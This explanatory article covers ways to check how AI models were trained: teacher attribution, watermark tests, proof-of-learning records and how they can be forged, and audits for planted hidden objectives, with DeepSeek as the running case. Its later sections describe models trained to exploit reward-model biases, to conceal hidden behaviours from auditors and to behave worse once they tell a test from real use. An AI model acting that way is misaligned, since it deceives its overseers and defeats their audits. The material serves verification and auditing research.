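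A model's writing style can help identify it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences lay mainly in word choice, but they persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarized the text.

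Identifying a model's teacher is harder than identifying the model, because a student mixes its teacher's habits with those of its own base model. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) describes an attempt to pick the right teacher from five candidates. The similarity between the student's answers and each teacher's was not enough to identify the right one. Comparing typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked much better than guessing but still produced many mistakes.

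A newer method called SCOUT also uses patterns of this kind. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a student model's patterns differed from each candidate teacher's, and compared this with how much the candidates differed from each other. SCOUT consistently identified the right teacher for publicly released models, even when developers had trained them further after distillation. It needs only text, so outsiders could try it on DeepSeek's models. It can also return no teacher, which matters because the real one may not be among the candidates.

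AI-written text on the web can distort the results of all these tests. A model that picked up Claude's phrasing from web pages may look like one trained directly on Claude's answers. An investigator could compare the suspected model with another developer's model trained on web pages from the same period. If the suspected model resembled Claude much more closely than the other model did, web text would be a less likely explanation.

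A difference in style doesn't prove that two models had different teachers, either. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that small differences in training, such as the order of the data or the random numbers used, can give models recognizable styles. According to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), tests based on similar outputs are not always reliable.

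Some tests identify a model's parent, the model it was modified from, instead of its teacher, the model whose answers it was trained on. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers with those of the suspected parent and of unrelated models. For the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, the parent is Qwen and the teacher is R1. If DeepSeek trained its own base model on Claude's answers, such a test would not identify Claude.

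### How does a watermark test work?

A watermark can provide much stronger evidence, but the teacher's owner has to add it in advance. In a common method, before each new token, a program combines the last few tokens with a secret key to select a list of marked tokens, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers won't normally notice, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count how many of the text's tokens were on them.

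Suppose each list contains half the vocabulary, and an investigator scores 10,000 tokens written by a suspected student. Without a watermark, about 5,000 of them should be marked. The standard deviation, which measures how much this count typically varies by chance, is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. If the investigator counts 5,200 marked tokens, that is 200, or four standard deviations, above the expected number. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 30,000 tests.

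The general formula is

standard deviations above chance = (m − γN) / √(N × γ × (1 − γ))

where N is the number of tokens scored, m is the number that are marked, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each list.

A student model usually picks up only a faint trace of its teacher's watermark, so the test needs a lot of text. If 51% of the student's tokens are marked, compared with 50% by chance, the result is only two standard deviations above chance with 10,000 tokens, but ten with 250,000.

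Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), using lists that covered a quarter of the vocabulary. They used a Llama 2 model to write about 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark when only 5% of the training data was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. With access only to the student's answers, they needed about 10%.

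If the teacher's owner had kept copies of the text it sent to the student's developer, 1% was enough in both cases. An American company that keeps records of suspicious accounts would therefore have an advantage if it had watermarked the answers.

The count also has to exclude any text that the student model repeats from its prompt. The researchers' prompts contained the watermark, so a student could test positive just by repeating parts of them. Until the researchers excluded these repetitions, their test wrongly flagged models that had never trained on watermarked text.

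The owner must have added the watermark before the student's developer collected the text, and must still have the key. It also helps to know what kind of text the student trained on. When a student had trained on English text, testing it in other languages gave much weaker evidence. Further training weakens the trace too. In one test, fine-tuning the student on human-written text raised the chance of a false alarm from about 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10⁸, though the evidence was still very strong.

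Investigators should also test student models whose teacher had no watermark. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermark passed from a teacher to a distilled Llama model, but the test falsely flagged comparison students at slightly above the intended 1% rate.

A positive watermark test shows that the student model trained on watermarked text, but not how the developer got that text. Some of it could have come from the web, though a developer is unlikely to get 5% of its fine-tuning data from one company's model by accident. The main public accusations against DeepSeek are based on account records and anonymous sources, not on a watermark test.

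### Recording training as it happens

Checking whether a developer followed its stated procedure requires a record made during training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a method for this. The developer regularly saves the model's weights as checkpoints and records the data used between them. A checker then picks some checkpoints at random, repeats the training from each one, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

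The method was originally meant to show that someone had done the work of training a model, for example in an ownership dispute. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a stricter version with two added protections, called proof-of-training-data, which aims to show what data the developer used.

First, the developer has to use a data order calculated from the dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset produces a different order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset later that fits the same checkpoints. Second, the checker tests what the model remembers. Language models predict text unusually well just after training on it, so each checkpoint should show signs of the data the developer claims to have just used. In the researchers' experiments, these tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training,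 not counting any reruns.

### How many segments does a checker have to rerun?

If 1% of the segments in a long record are false, a single random rerun has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance of catching at least one false segment in n reruns is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of detecting cheating is 63% with 100 reruns and 95% with 300. The total length of the record hardly matters, so reruns work well against a developer that cheats throughout a long training run.

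Rerunning randomly chosen segments of training works badly against a developer that cheats only once. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 reruns have only a 3% chance of finding it. Rarer cheating takes more reruns to catch. In a long record, the number of reruns needed for a 95% chance of catching a false segment is roughly three divided by the share of segments that are false.

Random checks can miss a false step even in a short training record. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) calculate in *ReplayAudit* that ten random checks of a 200-step record would catch a single false step 5% of the time. A checker would have to test 180 steps to have a 90% chance of catching it. This is a serious weakness because a developer may not need many false steps. The roughly 250 poisoned documents that gave models a simple backdoor could easily fit into one segment of a large training run.

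A checker can save work by starting with steps that look suspicious. When Xia and colleagues tested this method on a small Qwen model, it reduced checking time by 49% or 67% if the cheater had changed the learning rate, but increased it by 38% if the cheater had skipped some updates, which left few visible signs. The researchers decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of the planted faults, which a real checker wouldn't have.

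### How can a developer cheat?

The first weakness is that repeating a training step doesn't usually give exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. If a computer rounded every sum to a whole number, adding 0.4 and 0.4 and then 100 would give 101, but adding 0.4 and 100 and then 0.4 would give 100. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so a checker has to accept small differences in the weights.

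A forger can exploit a checker's tolerance for small differences between a rerun and the recorded checkpoint. Suppose the checker accepts differences of up to 1 unit, and the forger's finished model is 500 units from an invented starting point. The forger can invent 1,000 checkpoints, each half a unit from the last, along with training data that barely changes the weights. Each rerun then ends close enough to the next false checkpoint to pass.

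Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found ways to forge a training record that were more reliable and needed less computation. They also found that checking the largest updates first, which was meant to save time, lets a forger influence which updates the checker looks at. They concluded that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making proof-of-learning secure, and practical for very large models, as an unsolved problem.

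Proof-of-training-data prevents some of these attacks, but Choi and colleagues say that it can't detect small amounts of added data or backdoors planted with them. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model creates much of its training data during training and the developer can't fix the dataset in advance. That would exclude a large part of R1's training. The checker also has to see the data, code and weights, which a company may not want to show anyone.

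### Newer methods

Researchers have since made reruns more exact. Xia and colleagues require the developer to seal its record before anyone chooses which steps to check, so the developer can't alter those steps afterwards. They also make training repeatable down to the last digit on the same type of chip and software, so the checker can reject any difference. They planted three faults in a 100-step training run of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and random checks caught one on the eighth attempt. Making training repeatable increased the running time by 13% to 50% for a model of that size.

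In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further by making every training step repeatable on different kinds of chips. Their employer, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer, and many volunteers together could check the whole run. The drawback is that training took about five times as much computing time as an ordinary optimized version.

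*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that needs less computation. A program makes a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and adds it to a signed record. It also reruns a random 1% of updates during training. The system added at most 19% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model, and it caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model.

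In the same tests, the memory method from 2023 couldn't reliably detect undeclared additions. It can show that a model memorized the declared data, but not that the model was trained on nothing else. The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system also has a weakness, because it assumes that a dishonest developer can't break into a scrambled program running on the developer's own computer.

Cryptography might one day let a developer prove that it followed a training procedure without revealing its data or weights, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls this "prohibitively expensive" for a full training run of a large language model. It instead describes a way to prove how well a finished model performs on text chosen by an auditor. Producing the main parts of such a proof takes about two minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. But models trained in very different ways can get the same score, so the proof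 doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

The largest model in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. Methods that rerun training can't recover records the developer didn't keep, so R1's published weights aren't enough to let anyone repeat its training.

### Why an accurate record isn't enough

If DeepSeek had kept a perfect record of R1's fine-tuning, a checker could confirm that the company trained the model on the roughly 800,000 examples in its files and no others. The checker could not tell from the record whether the reasoning in those examples was correct, or whether an earlier model had passed on a hidden trait through them.

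To check how a finished model was trained, someone would also need a record for every earlier model that helped make its training examples. DeepSeek would have no such record for an American company's model.

An AI grader raises the same difficulty. A rerun can confirm that the grader gave an answer 0.7 points, but not that the answer deserved that score. If the grader makes the same mistake every time, the rerun will match the record even though the score is wrong.

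Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the developer recorded honestly from the scope of their system, so a pass means only that the checked steps match the record. Donaghy and colleagues similarly say that their audit does not remove a model's biases. People can use the audit to find out which data to examine for bias, which is an advantage over having a model whose data is secret.

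### Searching for a planted objective

The remaining option is to examine the finished model for unwanted traits. Researchers can test how well this works by planting a trait and seeing whether other people discover it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models that score AI answers, even when that made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that they had left out of this second stage.

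Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using several methods, including searching the data and studying the model's internal activity. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it.

This is encouraging for open-weight models, because anyone can study their internal activity. But the successful teams also had the training data, which DeepSeek has not published for R1. That data included documents that described the biases in plain language, which made their task easier still. The number lists that made student models prefer owls contained no such descriptions.

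Anthropic researchers later gave a similar task to AI agents. A single agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, but combining the results of many investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench*, published in 2026, extends the idea to 56 models that have 14 hidden behaviors among them and were trained not to admit them. Models that had learned their behavior from example conversations were harder to audit than those that had learned it from documents. Distilled models may therefore be harder to audit too, since student models usually learn from example answers.

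When a search finds no hidden objective, how reassuring that is depends on how likely the searchers were to find one if it existed. Suppose 10% of models like the one under investigation have a hidden objective. After a search finds nothing, the chance that this model has one falls to about 3% if the search was done by a team that finds such objectives three times out of four, but only to about 9% if it was done by an agent that finds them 13% of the time. For real models, nobody knows what percentage have hidden objectives, or whether natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

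Models can also sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, so a model that behaves well during an audit may behave worse afterwards.

### What has DeepSeek disclosed?

Without a full record, outsiders depend heavily on what a developer chooses to publish. Stanford CRFM based its assessment of DeepSeek largely on the company's public documents. The first 15 questions in its report concern data, and DeepSeek received credit for four of them. Two covered the sources and purpose of its synthetic data, and the other two covered how and why it filtered data.

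DeepSeek says it licenses some data under signed contracts but doesn't name the suppliers. It also doesn't name its largest public datasets, describe the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data, or say how much it paid them. Someone asked on GitHub for the name of the program DeepSeek uses to collect web pages and got no reply.

The scores measure how much DeepSeek disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true, so a developer could get full marks for a clear, detailed but false answer. Even the credit for synthetic data is based mainly on a passage about the few thousand readable examples that started R1's training.

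### What could peer review check?

When DeepSeek submitted the R1 paper to *Nature*, referees could question the company about its methods and ask for more detail. One referee, Arizona State University computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Anyone could also test R1's published weights and try the method on another model.

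Referees didn't rerun R1's training and had no independent way to confirm where all the data came from. R1's test scores also couldn't show what the training had taught it because, as Kambhampati pointed out, a model may have memorized the answers to a fixed set of questions.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, written by a critic of the paper, makes a similar complaint. DeepSeek's 83 pages of supplementary material list how many mathematics and programming problems it used. According to the critic, they don't explain exactly where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it or whether copyright was a problem. The critic still considers R1 a major technical contribution, but wants journals to require a standard description of training data.

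### What do the law's disclosure rules require?

The European Union requires more detail about synthetic data than California does. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template for this summary, companies state whether they generated synthetic data for training or had someone else do so. If they did, they have to name any general-purpose models on the market that they used, and give information about any other models they used, including their own unreleased ones.

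The requirement took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before it took effect. The later deadline applies to the first versions of V3 and R1, but not to V3.2 or V4. If DeepSeek offers V4 in the EU and generated training data for it with Claude, the summary should name Claude. AI-written pages that a company happened to collect from the web would normally count as web data.

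California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a general description of their training data and state whether they used synthetic data. They may explain why they needed synthetic data, but the law doesn't specifically require them to name the model that generated it.

Neither law requires a developer to keep a record that would let an outsider rerun the training. A developer that had secretly trained on Claude's answers could truthfully answer yes to California's question about synthetic data without naming Claude.
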